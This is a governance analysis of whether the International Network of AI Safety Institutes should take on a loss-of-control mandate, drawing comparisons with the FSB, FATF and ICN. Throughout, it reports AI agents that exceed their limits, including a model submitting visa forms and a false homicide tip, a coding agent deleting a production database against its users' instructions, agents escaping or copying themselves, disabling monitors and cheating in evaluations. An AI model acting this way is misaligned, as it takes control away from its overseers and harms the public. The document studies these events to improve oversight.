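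CAISI still has good access to developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in 2024, and The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports later agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says these three agreements cover pre-release tests, post-release assessments and research. Post-release assessments would be especially useful for loss of control, because an agent in daily use encounters situations that testers didn't think to set up.

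#### What the June 2026 order added

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the White House had cut the review period to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier draft. The order says its testing framework does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

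NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a supporting role in the early-access framework. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the Treasury and the departments responsible for the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency must design the framework in consultation with NIST and other bodies. These departments must also build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities to determine which models the framework covers.

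The process would catch some of the models that matter for loss of control. But it could miss a model that is mediocre at hacking and very good at hiding its actions from a supervisor, because the threshold would not take hiding into account. Officials might also be unable to share classified results with the Network. CAISI's own unclassified evaluations are probably the more useful part of the American system for a joint test.

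#### Relevant work under other names

The American institute, CAISI, does some work on loss of control without calling it that. It has published on agents that cheat in evaluations, and NIST lists a new CAISI document on "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response" in training and evaluation. That document is close to what a laboratory would need when an agent escapes during a test. CAISI had earlier planned new recommendations drawing on a workshop about AI incident management. Developers may follow or ignore such guidance.

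NIST's AI consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, dropped "safety" from its name in 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* listed six task groups, including one for chemical and biological security but none for loss of control. A group on "risks and impacts" could take it up. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that names loss of control, but Stix and colleagues noted that it would make the Department of Energy responsible for evaluating the danger. If the bill passed, the main American expertise on the subject might develop outside the institute that attends the Network's meetings.

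CAISSI has meanwhile moved closer to the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would join the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. By November, two former officials had told the AP that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff will soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. Both could happen, in which case the center's foreign partners would benefit from its extra money but suffer from its reduced freedom to publish.

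### Washington's reporting demand

The strongest American language about controlling AI has come from a different body, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days later it announced that AI companies must report incidents and repair the harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

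A disclosure by Anthropic prompted the announcement. During testing, one of the company's models had submitted 20 visa applications through the public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. A department official said that nobody had processed the applications and that the model had not broken into any system (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Police in Philadelphia said they had received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model.

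The task force said that "this notification and remediation process is not optional" and that it would not tolerate delay. The demand covers all AI companies and extends to models in testing, where the EU's position is uncertain. It also sets a lower threshold for reporting than the AI Act, under which twenty unprocessed visa forms would hardly count as a serious incident.

It is unclear whether the demand is legally binding. Curi and colleagues pointed out that the task force had not said how it would enforce the demand or what penalty a company would face. The task force cited a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, apparently the voluntary accord of late September. Eight days after the announcement, Clayton appeared on television, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* described mandatory reporting as something the task force was still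 considering. The task force has until early February 2027 to send its recommendations to the president.

At the task force's first meeting, members agreed to address "model control and accountability", which is closer to loss of control than anything in CAISSI's remit, and to develop procedures for early warnings from the laboratories. But NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reported that they had not discussed any new laws or rules. In November, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, they were still working on national standards for reporting.

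Officials do have other means of pressure. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, cited existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, and MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported that the government was looking for ways to check companies' claims independently. The task force's leading members also include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can bring cases against companies that mislead consumers. A developer that wants government contracts will probably report when the White House tells it to. Such pressure is still a weaker basis than the EU's, since a company could contest the demand in court and a later administration could drop it without repealing anything.

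The visa case also shows why a duty to report immediately may not produce prompt reports. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, about four months after the first application, and told the State Department on 8 October. A stricter rule might have prevented the two-week delay after the discovery, but not the months of delay before it, when nobody at the company seems to have known. Reuters reported that other developers had also disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them.

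Who receives these reports matters to the Network as much as when they are sent. The task force told companies to inform the government and the people affected, but it did not mention CAISI or any foreign institute. The United States could end up with the world's best collection of incident reports while its Network member has no authority to discuss them.

### What all ten could promise

The simplest mandate would give every member the same tasks. Suppose that, under this mandate, the members want to prepare for the next time a model under test starts sending forms to a government website.

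The mandate might begin with a duty to obtain the developer's account of a loss-of-control event. Only the EU AI Office could demand one, and its right to do so is doubtful if the model is unreleased. Members could therefore be required only to ask for an account, and Kenya has no institute that could do so.

A duty to test similar models for the same behaviour would also be hard to meet. The UK and the US could request access under their agreements with developers. Institutes without such agreements could test only models that anyone can download or rent, which excludes unreleased models. A small institute might also have to drop its other work to run the tests. The members would probably promise to run tests only "where feasible".

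If the members promised to tell one another what they knew, the promise would cover only information that each was free to share, which they already plan to exchange under the mission statement. The AI Office must protect companies' secrets, CAISSI might not have seen the reports, and the British institute would have to consider what its agreements with developers allow.

A common duty of this kind would not give anyone access to the logs. It would still have some value, because it would put the words "loss of control" in a joint text that an official in Ottawa or Tokyo could cite when asking for staff.

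### Different duties for different members

The members could instead take on duties that match their powers. *Signals in the Noise* similarly proposes an international arrangement of linked bodies for monitoring, in which safety institutes provide access to information that companies and governments do not publish. The proposal is based on which signs of trouble an outsider can detect. For example, it rates transcripts that users post online as highly feasible to monitor. It rates detecting an AI system copying itself across computers as low in feasibility for outsiders, but high for those with regulatory access.

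This favours dividing the work among members. The AI Office could request developers' records of unexpected copying or outside connections for models on the European market. The UK could test for the same behaviour before release. CAISSI could continue turning what laboratories learn from incidents into guidance. Singapore, which led the Network's exercise on agents, could maintain the test scenarios, and Canada, which has written about what evaluators should share, could work out what to keep confidential. Members with few staff, such as Kenya, could collect public transcripts in languages that the larger institutes don't read, which requires no legal power.

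Giving each institute its own duties would let the Network make full use of its strongest members, whereas a uniform duty would limit them to what the weakest can do. It would also make it easier to identify which institute has failed to do its part. For example, if the UK had undertaken to test three models a year and tested only one, the other members could ask why. A shared duty to "contribute to research on loss of control" would leave no particular institute at fault when the research did not appear.

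This arrangement would be fragile, though. Most of the expensive work would fall on two or three members, whose taxpayers would be paying to protect other countries' citizens as well as their own. The other members would come to rely on them, and if the British institute lost its access to American models, no other member outside the United States could easily take its place. The smaller members might also resent a text that permanently limited them to a supporting role.

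The AI Act also restricts information sharing. It lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in other countries if they have agreed on how to protect it, but most of the Network's other members are not regulators. The AI Office might therefore obtain the records that the British institute needs to design a realistic test and be unable to share them. It could send a summary that identified no company, or the two sides could negotiate a special arrangement, but either would take time and lose detail.

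Sharing information in the other direction, from the UK to the AI Office, is harder. Developers let the British and American institutes test their models partly because neither can punish them. If the UK had to pass its findings to the AI Office, any voluntary test could produce evidence for an enforcement case, and a cautious company lawyer would advise against the next one. The members could agree that the UK will share its methods and scenarios but never a result tied to a particular company, which would probably keep developers cooperating. But if the British institute then found that a model disables its monitors, it would be barred from telling the AI Office, the only member able to take the model off the market.

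## Legal form: what the Network lacks and how comparable networks obtained it

If members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes took on different duties, they would need a text that set out those duties and stayed in force after the officials who agreed to it had left. The Network has no such text. Its joint statement at launch named areas of work but set no rules for how members make decisions, who pays for joint work or who keeps the records. Financial regulators, anti-money-laundering officials and competition agencies also began with loose arrangements, and all three groups obtained written mandates without a treaty.

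### What the Network cannot do for itself

The Network has no legal personality, which means it cannot own property, sign contracts or appear in court in its own name. If the members wanted to hire an engineer for a joint test, one of the governments would have to employ her. If each member contributed $100,000 towards shared computing, one member would have to hold the money in its own account, under that country's spending rules.

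If the members kept a shared record of cases in which AI agents had evaded their operators, it would in practice belong to the government that stored it. That government's laws on secrecy and public access would determine who could read it. A member that distrusted those laws would probably leave out the details the others most needed.

The heads of the institutes launched the Network, and they can commit only their own organisations, within their remits. A director can promise ten days of an engineer's time, but cannot promise that another ministry will use its powers to investigate a company. The French institute is not a separate legal entity, so one of the bodies behind it would have to sign even a simple contract on its behalf.

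The Network also has no one with the authority to speak for all ten members. The British and American institutes described its aims quite differently in February 2026, and no rule determines which account is official. In an emergency, a minister who asked for the Network's assessment of an escaped AI agent might get several answers or none.

If a member government breaks a promise, the other members can only complain. Most of these gaps would close if the Network became a legal person, but it still could not enforce promises, because an organisation can have a bank account and staff without having any power over its members.

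### A coordinator and a secretariat

When the UK became coordinator, its government said the role would involve "helping shape" global work on measuring AI. It announced no staff, budget or list of duties. The officials who do the work are British civil servants and answer to British ministers.

This hardly matters while the coordinator arranges meetings and circulates drafts. It would matter more if an AI agent escaped from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, while the British government was trying to persuade the company to expand there. The coordinator's staff would have to decide how much to tell nine other governments about a company their own ministers were courting.

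The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators to deal with threats to the financial system. Its first charter required secretariat staff to owe their duty "entirely to the FSB and to no other authorities or institutions" (Financial Stability Board, 2009). The members together appoint the head of the secretariat, who takes instructions from the FSB's chair.

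A secretariat does not have to employ its own staff. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) directly employs none of the people who work for it, according to its *FSB Annual Financial Report* (2026). Most have contracts with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank owned by central banks that houses the FSB in Basel, and a few remain employees of the organisations that lent them. The FSB also has no assets or liabilities.

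In the year to March 2026, the FSB had an average of 38 staff for 70 member institutions, at a cost of 15.2 million Swiss francs, or about 400,000 francs per person, even though the BIS provides the offices for free. At the same staffing ratio and cost per person, the Network would have five or six staff and spend a little over 2 million francs a year. Ten governments could easily afford this together, but it would be a large sum for one of the smaller institutes.

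The International Competition Network (ICN), an association of competition authorities, has an arrangement somewhere between the two. Under its *Operational Framework* (2025), one member oversees the secretariat for a renewable two-year term and shares the work with others. The secretariat has a written list of functions, such as keeping records and managing money, and a steering group of members directs its work. The ICN's *Statement of achievements* (2025) reports that the Italian authority has taken over as "anchor agency" for a team drawn from several members.

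National officials run the ICN's secretariat, but the other members can check their work against its list of tasks, and the steering group can choose someone else when the term ends. At their next meeting, the Network's members could set a similar list and a fixed term for the UK's role, at almost no cost.

### Five steps of formality

Governments that want to work together can choose among several kinds of text. The table runs from the least formal to the most formal.

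| Text | Who must approve it | What it can assign | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Heads of the institutes, usually after checking with their ministries | A subject for joint work | Give anyone the money or authority to do the work |
| Terms of reference | The members together | Roles, deadlines, decision rules, the coordinator's duties | Commit other ministries, or money the institutes do not control |
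| Memorandum of understanding | A minister or official with authority over each signatory | Specific duties for named bodies, rules for handling confidential material | Override secrecy laws or compel a company |
| Charter with a secretariat | Ministers or leaders, or senior officials acting for them | Regular assessments, peer reviews, public reports, staff who serve all members | Create legal duties, if it follows the usual model |
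| Treaty | Governments, and in many countries parliament | Legal duties for states, inspections, an organisation with its own powers | In most cases, bind companies without national laws to carry it out |

A text's legal force depends on its wording and on what the signatories intended, not on its title. The Charter of the United Nations is a treaty, but the FSB's charter is not, and its last part includes the sentence "This Charter is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations." The *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), which governs the main international body against money laundering, contains the same sentence with "Mandate" in place of "Charter".

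Two of the most influential bodies in international finance therefore work under mandates that no court would enforce. The Network's members could likewise give it a written mandate for loss-of-control risk without signing a treaty. A member that ignored the mandate would face questions from the others but no legal penalty.

A joint statement would be enough for a naming mandate, since the members would only be adding a subject to their list. A coordinating mandate would need at least terms of reference, which could specify who classifies an incident and when the yearly risk assessment is due. The members would need a charter with a secretariat if they wanted the work to continue when the coordinator lost interest or its government changed.

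Two or three members can sign a memorandum of understanding on a specific matter without waiting for the rest. The British institute and the EU's AI Office, for example, could use one to agree on how to exchange test scenarios. The British and American governments already signed a memorandum on testing AI models in April 2024.

A binding mandate is different because it involves power over someone who has not agreed to cooperate. Suppose the ten members agreed in a charter that each would ask developers in its country for an agent's logs within three days of a breakout. Each member could carry out that task, but a developer that refused would be breaking the law only if its own country's law required it to hand over the logs.

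A treaty could oblige states to pass such a law. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate would have to consent to the treaty. In the UK, the government would normally have to lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. Governments can also pass the law without a treaty, as the EU has done with the AI Act, and the Network could then help national authorities apply their laws in similar ways. A treaty would mainly be useful if countries would act only if others were bound to do the same.

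### How a forum became the Financial Stability Board

The FSB began as the Financial Stability Forum, which the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 set up in February 1999, after a series of financial crises in Asia and elsewhere. Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016) traces the Forum to the findings of the Tietmeyer Report and notes that it had a very small secretariat.

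Membership of the Forum carried no obligations, according to Helleiner's *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board* (2010). In 2000 the Forum drew up a list that sorted offshore financial centres by the strength of their regulation and their willingness to cooperate. It then became much less active, and by 2005 it had declared the list "no longer operative". Like the Network's members today, the Forum's members exchanged views and published reports but had no obligations to one another. But the Forum had its own staff and more senior members.

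After the financial crisis broke out in 2007, the G7 asked the Forum to draft a plan for regulatory reform, which it released in April 2008. The G20 leaders held their first summit that November, and their agenda followed the Forum's plan very closely. On 2 April 2009, in their *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System*, they agreed to re-establish the Forum as the FSB, with a broader mandate.

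The next day, BIS's *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009) announced that the FSB would have a full-time secretary general and a larger secretariat, and would admit the remaining G20 countries, Spain and the European Commission. The members then wrote a charter, which took effect on 25 September, less than six months after the leaders' decision. The only outside approval the charter mentions is from the governing bodies of international institutions such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

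Under the charter, member countries committed to implement international financial standards and undergo periodic peer reviews. In January 2010 they also agreed to have the IMF and the World Bank assess their financial sectors every five years, and to publish the detailed results. Previously these assessments had been voluntary, and governments could block publication. Helleiner points out that by September 2008 neither the United States nor China had undergone an assessment or begun one.

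The Financial Stability Board (FSB) assessed risks and reviewed its members for more than three years before it had legal personality. In its *Report to the G20 Los Cabos Summit on Strengthening FSB Capacity, Resources* (2012), the members decided that a treaty-based organisation was not appropriate "at this juncture" and that an association under Swiss law, a form also open to sports clubs, would be enough. The FSB became an association in January 2013.

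The Financial Stability Board (FSB) did not gain any power over its members by becoming an association. Under its current articles of association, it can enter a legal commitment only if the members' plenary approves, and any member may leave at any time (Financial Stability Board, 2025). Its revised charter did add a duty to report regularly to the G20's finance ministers and leaders (Financial Stability Board, 2012). The Network's members are not required to report as a group to any equivalent body.

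Helleiner explains the FSB's creation partly by American interests. After the crisis, American officials were under pressure to regulate banks more strictly, but they feared that business would move to countries with looser rules. Common standards let them tighten regulation with less risk of losing business. American officials might reason similarly about AI, but probably only after they had decided to impose strict rules on American developers.

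The FSB also shows the limits of a charter without legal force. In an interim review summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* (2025), the FSB found that members had not completely achieved "full, timely and consistent implementation" of the main reforms of the past 15 years. According to the FSB's *Annual report*, the next phase of the review will examine why implementation has slowed.

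Peer review can also miss a lot. Helleiner describes how, before 2009, some countries practiced "mock" compliance, adopting standards without really following them, especially where outsiders found compliance hard to check. Safeguards against loss of control would be at least as hard to check. For instance, a government could report that its developers monitor their agents even if no one had tested whether an agent can switch the monitoring off.

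### Peer review and public listing at the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 countries called for it at their 1989 Paris summit out of concern about the laundering of drug money. They meant it to be temporary, and its original mandate had it finishing its work in 1990. Its members extended the mandate several times, and in April 2019 their ministers approved one without an end date. A commentary on the *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* notes that the FATF is not based on a treaty and that its recommendations are not binding.

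The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, provides the FATF's secretariat at its Paris headquarters. FATF members each pay an equal base fee plus an amount calculated on the OECD's scale. This might suit the Network better than the FSB's arrangement, because the Network has no rich host like the BIS. Kenya and Singapore are not in the OECD, but this need not exclude them, since the FATF includes OECD non-members such as Singapore, China and India.

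FATF members promise to implement its recommendations in full and to let other members evaluate their compliance. The evaluators check whether a country has the necessary laws and whether those laws work in practice. For example, a country might require banks to report suspicious payments but have nobody to investigate the reports. The FATF publishes the evaluations, so a member cannot hide an embarrassing result. Under the Network's mission statement, by contrast, each member decides which test results to share.

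The FATF also publicly names countries with serious weaknesses. Its *Public Statement June 2019* (2019) called on members, and urged all other countries, to advise their banks to carry out extra checks on business with Iran, such as asking for the reasons for transactions and monitoring these relationships more closely. The FATF cannot give orders to banks, but national regulators can, and if they follow the FATF's call, customers from the listed country face delays and refusals in many places at once. In its annual report for 2018–19, the FATF said it had added five countries to its monitoring process that year and removed one.

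A similar list from the Network would be much weaker. Suppose the members found that a country was letting its developers test powerful agents with an open internet connection. They could say so publicly, but the country would face no material consequences unless someone else acted, for example if government buyers refused its developers' models or cloud companies demanded proof of better safeguards. Most of the institutes cannot instruct either group to do this.

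Peer review would also have less to examine, because nearly every country has banks but only a few have companies that build the most capable AI systems. A review of how Kenya or Australia supervises such developers would have little to cover. Reviewers could instead check whether each member was ready for an incident, for example by asking who would receive a warning at night and which official could order a compromised government system disconnected. Members could publish the findings in general terms without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

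### The informal International Competition Network

Competition officials from 14 jurisdictions launched the ICN in October 2001, without a crisis to prompt them. Their founding text was a memorandum on its establishment and operation. During the 1990s, more and more countries had begun to review mergers, so several authorities might examine the same deal under different rules. The EU wanted the World Trade Organization (WTO) to negotiate common rules, while the United States preferred cooperation among the authorities. According to *In the absence of global antitrust law*, the WTO's relatively brief involvement stimulated interest in alternatives such as the ICN.

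Competition authorities set up the International Competition Network (ICN) themselves, and they still adopt its rules. A new member accepts the rules by letter, and the ICN's work creates no binding rights or obligations. The rules encourage members to do at least one listed activity a year, such as attending events, contributing to joint work or giving money. Members can also answer a yearly request about what they have done and which ICN products they have used. The Network could copy this yearly request almost at once, and an institute that had done nothing on loss of control would then have to report that in writing.

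The ICN's decision rule could matter even more to the Network. Its steering group acts by consensus, which the ICN's rules define as the support or abstention of "almost all" members. A member that disagrees can record its dissent, but the decision stands. The FSB treats a decision as approved if nobody objects, so one objection can hold it up.

The FSB's rule would let any one of the ten governments keep loss of control out of a mandate, while the ICN's rule would let nine go ahead without the tenth. But nobody could force an outvoted member to take part in the work afterwards. If that member were the United States, the others would have a mandate but much less contact with the developers of the strongest models.

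The International Competition Network's separate framework on fair procedures accommodates differences in national law. Each participating authority states that it intends in good faith to follow a set of principles as far as its law allows. It can declare a limit on its participation if its law prevents it from applying one of them. AI institutes could make similar declarations. The British institute, for example, could declare that it is unable to demand a developer's records. With a phrase such as "as appropriate", readers cannot tell whether a member is unable to act or merely unwilling.

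Evidence on how well the informal model works is mixed. Kovacic (2015) observed that a growing number of countries had competition systems reflecting the ICN's recommended practices, but found the full extent of adherence unclear. He also asked whether the ICN could remain effective as a purely virtual network or would need a separate, formal secretariat. Ten years later, the ICN's members revised its rules and kept the shared arrangement.

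The International Competition Network (ICN) has no permanent staff and depends on the time its members can spare. *ICN Vision for its Third Decade* (2022) acknowledges that international work competes for an authority's resources and gives way when enforcement becomes pressing. Some members have still given a lot of time. In a column, five participants from the US Federal Trade Commission counted nearly 100 years of ICN experience among them (FTC, 2020). The American AI institute, which lost two directors within months in 2026, would find it hard to offer such continuity.

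In a serious incident, AI institutes would face the same conflict between joint work and urgent work at home, because each government would want its few specialists to advise its own ministers. A secretariat of five people could not investigate the incident in the specialists' place, but it could keep each of the ten governments informed of what the others had learned.

### Whether the members can carry out what they agree

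The people who take decisions in these three bodies can usually implement those decisions in their own countries, or at least start the process. The ICN admits only authorities that enforce competition law. The FSB's plenary consists largely of central bank governors, heads of regulatory agencies, deputy finance ministers and their deputies. A governor who agrees to a new standard for supervising banks may need parliament to change the law, but in many cases can instruct the central bank's own supervisors to apply it.

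Of the Network's members, only the EU's AI Office would clearly meet the ICN's standard for admission. If the ten institutes signed a commitment like the FSB's to implement common standards for developers, most would have to rely on another part of their government to carry it out.

A better charter would not solve this problem. But the comparison does hold for work the institutes do themselves. They can adopt a common test for agents that disable their monitors, run it on a fixed schedule and report the results in the same format. Each could also let two other members inspect its methods and publish their findings. This would apply the FATF's method to the quality of the institutes' own testing, which they control.

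For tasks that require power over developers, members could send more than one authority, as most countries do at the FSB. The United States, for instance, sends its Treasury, central bank and securities regulator there. In the Network, Korea could add its science ministry, which can investigate companies, and the United States could add whichever office ends up collecting incident reports. Promises made by such delegations would be more credible.

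Meetings would also become more political, and technical staff might speak less frankly in front of officials from several ministries. Developers might be less willing to let the British institute test their models if its staff regularly met with regulators.

The Network could separate the role of ministers from that of technical experts, as the FATF does. FATF ministers meet every two years to set priorities and review the mandate, and officials and technical experts do the work in between. The FATF's president reports to the ministers every year. In the Network, ministers could adopt the mandate and receive a yearly report on loss of control, while the institutes continued to run the tests and handle the details. The institutes would then be accountable to people who could change the law.

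None of these arrangements would guarantee that a member stayed. FSB members can leave altogether, and its articles also let them withdraw from particular activities or decisions that conflict with their own law or policy. Its Russian members are still listed but have agreed not to take part in meetings for now. A charter could not keep the United States in the Network if it lost interest, and even a treaty might not, because many treaties allow a state to withdraw after giving notice.

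## What a written mandate would have to say

A charter with a secretariat would achieve little unless it specified what the Network had to do about loss of control. The members would have to agree on which events the mandate covers, what to do about them and when, what to tell one another, how to make decisions, and who receives the results. Think tanks have advised the Network on many of these points, but mostly in relation to AI safety in general.

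### Published proposals for the Network

Several think tanks published ideas for the Network's design shortly before its launch in November 2024. None of the proposals described here would have made the Network explicitly responsible for loss of control.

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, came closest to proposing a mandate that names specific risks. It recommended that the members publish a statement of the Network's goals and scope, and that they consider drawing up a comprehensive list of the risks they would test for. That list could have included loss of control, but the mission statement the members issued soon afterwards contained no list of risks.

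Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, went into more detail about organisation in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They proposed voting rights for members with established institutes, a small secretariat and, in time, a clearing house for information. They also suggested standing working groups for priorities such as monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. They came closest to discussing loss of control when they noted that existing tests could not show whether AI systems might act autonomously in unexpected ways.

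The Future Society's *Safer together*, also written before the launch, suggested that the Network could provide a rapid international response to AI failures, with agreed procedures for sharing data, evaluating systems jointly and communicating in an emergency. Together, the three proposals contain most of what a coordinating mandate would need, but none names the specific danger it would address.

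Others have identified loss of control as a danger but turned to bodies other than the Network. The Future of Life Institute (2024) called it the chief global risk from AI and wanted the February 2025 Paris summit to help build a common understanding of it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) assigned the subject to a working group of a United Nations panel, which would also agree on a definition of risk and propose thresholds. The monitoring body that Bollinger and colleagues proposed in *Signals in the Noise* would also be separate from the Network. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty, which would belong with the binding mandates.

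### What the Network could answer for

A body can be responsible for knowing about a risk, for coordinating what others do about it, or for the outcome. Suppose an AI agent copies itself out of a developer's test environment onto rented servers in three countries.

Members of a Network responsible for knowing about the risk would have failed if none of them had examined whether such agents could copy themselves, or if they had heard of earlier attempts and kept no record. Members responsible for coordinating would have failed if officials in one of the three countries learned about the copies from a newspaper. Members responsible for the outcome would have failed if the copies did serious damage, even if they had predicted the escape and warned everyone in time.

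A technical network could accept responsibility for knowing, because that concerns the quality of its own work. It could also accept limited responsibility for coordinating, because its members can alert one another, agree on a description of the event and advise their governments, but they cannot direct the police forces and cloud companies that would have to shut the servers down.

The mandate should not make the institutes responsible for whether loss of control occurs. Developers decide what an agent can reach, and governments decide what developers must do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance with a Cambridge colleague, recommends dividing responsibility according to each actor's actual control over models and permissions, access to information and ability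 to respond. By that standard, the institutes would bear very little of the responsibility.

The institutes also have nowhere near the authority to take the measures that might stop a serious incident. Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists among these measures shutting down national computer networks and, at the extreme, power supplies. The head of a testing institute could not order either, and few people would want the institute to have that power.

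#### Blame without powers

Critics could object that a body with responsibility but no powers exists only to take the blame. For example, a developer might refuse to give an institute an agent's logs, leaving the institute to write a limited assessment without them. If the agent later escaped, a minister might ask why the institute had failed to predict it.

This is a good argument against making the Network responsible for outcomes, but a much weaker one against a duty to assess and report. A weather service is responsible for its forecasts and warnings, but not for the storm. Without any power over developers, the members could likewise publish what they know about loss of control, how confident they are, and what they asked for and did not receive. The list of refusals would help a parliament considering a disclosure law see how often voluntary requests fail.

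The reply has limits. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to record that the developer refused a request. The members could address this by publishing totals without naming companies, but there are so few leading developers that readers might guess which ones had refused. And if nearly every request failed, the members could fully meet their duty with a report that gave ministers almost no information about the risk.

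### Which events count

If a mandate named loss of control without defining it, each institute would use its own definition. One might count every chatbot that broke a rule, while another might count only agents that had escaped onto the internet. Their totals could not be added or compared, and a rise in one country's total might only mean that its officials had become more diligent.

Stix and colleagues warn that if the definition is vague, officials may overlook real early signs of loss of control, and may also raise the alarm over events that fall well short of it until people stop taking the subject seriously. They cite a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing. The incident arguably meets the EU Code of Practice's definition but not the International AI Safety Report's, because the users easily regained control.

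The bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the US defines loss of control so widely that it covers most misalignment. As Stix and colleagues quote it, the definition includes any system that "pursues goals that are different from those intended".

#### Whose control, and does damage matter?

A definition also has to state who is supposed to have control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that one group may have control where another has lost it. If a hospital cannot stop a scheduling agent but the vendor can, the hospital has lost control and the vendor has not. A mandate that refers only to "human control" leaves members to argue about whether this case counts as loss of control.

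The members could also disagree about events that do no damage. Barrett and colleagues distinguish between loss of control as a harm in itself and as a hazard, a state that may lead to harm. On either view, an agent that runs unsupervised for a weekend and breaks nothing is worth recording. If the mandate covered only events that caused injury or financial loss, the members would miss it, along with most of the evidence they could use to prevent something worse.

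The mandate should cover precursors to loss of control, meaning attempts by a system to avoid monitoring, correction or shutdown without being told to. Failed attempts are probably much more common than successful ones, and they show evaluators what to test for. Attempts made on instruction should not count, because researchers often tell a model to resist shutdown to see whether it can. Counting those runs would make the laboratory that ran the most of these tests appear to have the most dangerous systems.

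#### Grading by severity

The members would need a way to distinguish a failed attempt from a catastrophe. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

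They arrived at these degrees by reviewing 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They set the upper limit of Deviation at about $1.4 billion, adapted from the threshold US agencies used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data was a national-level event.

The 12 scenarios cost from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so all of them lie above the $1.4 billion limit and the lowest degree contains no examples. Researchers have written about disasters, but a network of evaluators would spend nearly all its time on events far below that limit, and would have to put a failed escape and a week-long one in the same class.

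Another drawback of the scale for this purpose is that it doesn't measure persistence, or how hard it is to interrupt the harm, separately from severity. Stix and colleagues meant to grade events on both, but they had too little information to estimate persistence on its own, so they used the same dollar figure for each. Their graph therefore cannot show an event that does little financial damage but is hard to stop. The Network would want to hear early about such an event, for example an agent that does nothing harmful but that engineers fail to delete for two months.

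Gruetzemacher's scheme starts at an even higher level of severity, covering only catastrophic events. He separates adversarial incidents, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental ones, such as several systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise. Accidental incidents call for circuit breakers that operators install in advance, like the automatic halts on stock exchanges. Adversarial incidents call for planned escalation, because the system may adapt to each measure.

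For both kinds he describes three classes of response:

| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints |
| 1 | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across several countries |

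Distinguishing accidents from adversaries would help the Network, since the two call for different advice. The classes would be less useful because they grade what governments should do during a crisis. Gruetzemacher leaves out how to detect an incident and verify that it is real, the steps where evaluators can help most.

A scale for the Network could instead rank events by how hard it was for operators to regain control. The lowest level would cover attempts that a safeguard stopped. The next would cover events in which operators needed a few hours, and the one above it events in which they needed days or outside help. The top level could use the International AI Safety Report's 2026 wording. Members would then not have to choose between the two main definitions, because they would use the Code's to decide what to record and the Report's to identify the worst cases.

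### Tasks and triggers

A written mandate would have to give members specific tasks with deadlines. A mandate without tasks only puts a subject on the agenda. Vague tasks are hardly better, because members can "promote" research on loss of control by holding a seminar. If they have to publish an assessment by a fixed date, such as 31 March, everyone can see whether they have done it.

Such an assessment could cover what the strongest systems can do to escape control, how often they try, which incidents occurred during the year and what evaluators still cannot measure. For scientific material, the members could draw on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), where loss of control is one of five headings on risk assessment.

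The assessment should not say how much risk is acceptable. Adan and colleagues argued that this is a question of values rather than evidence and that the Network should not try to answer it. If tests suggest that an agent disables its monitor in one run out of 5,000, the institutes can report the figure and its uncertainty, but people who answer to voters should decide whether a hospital or an air force may use that agent.

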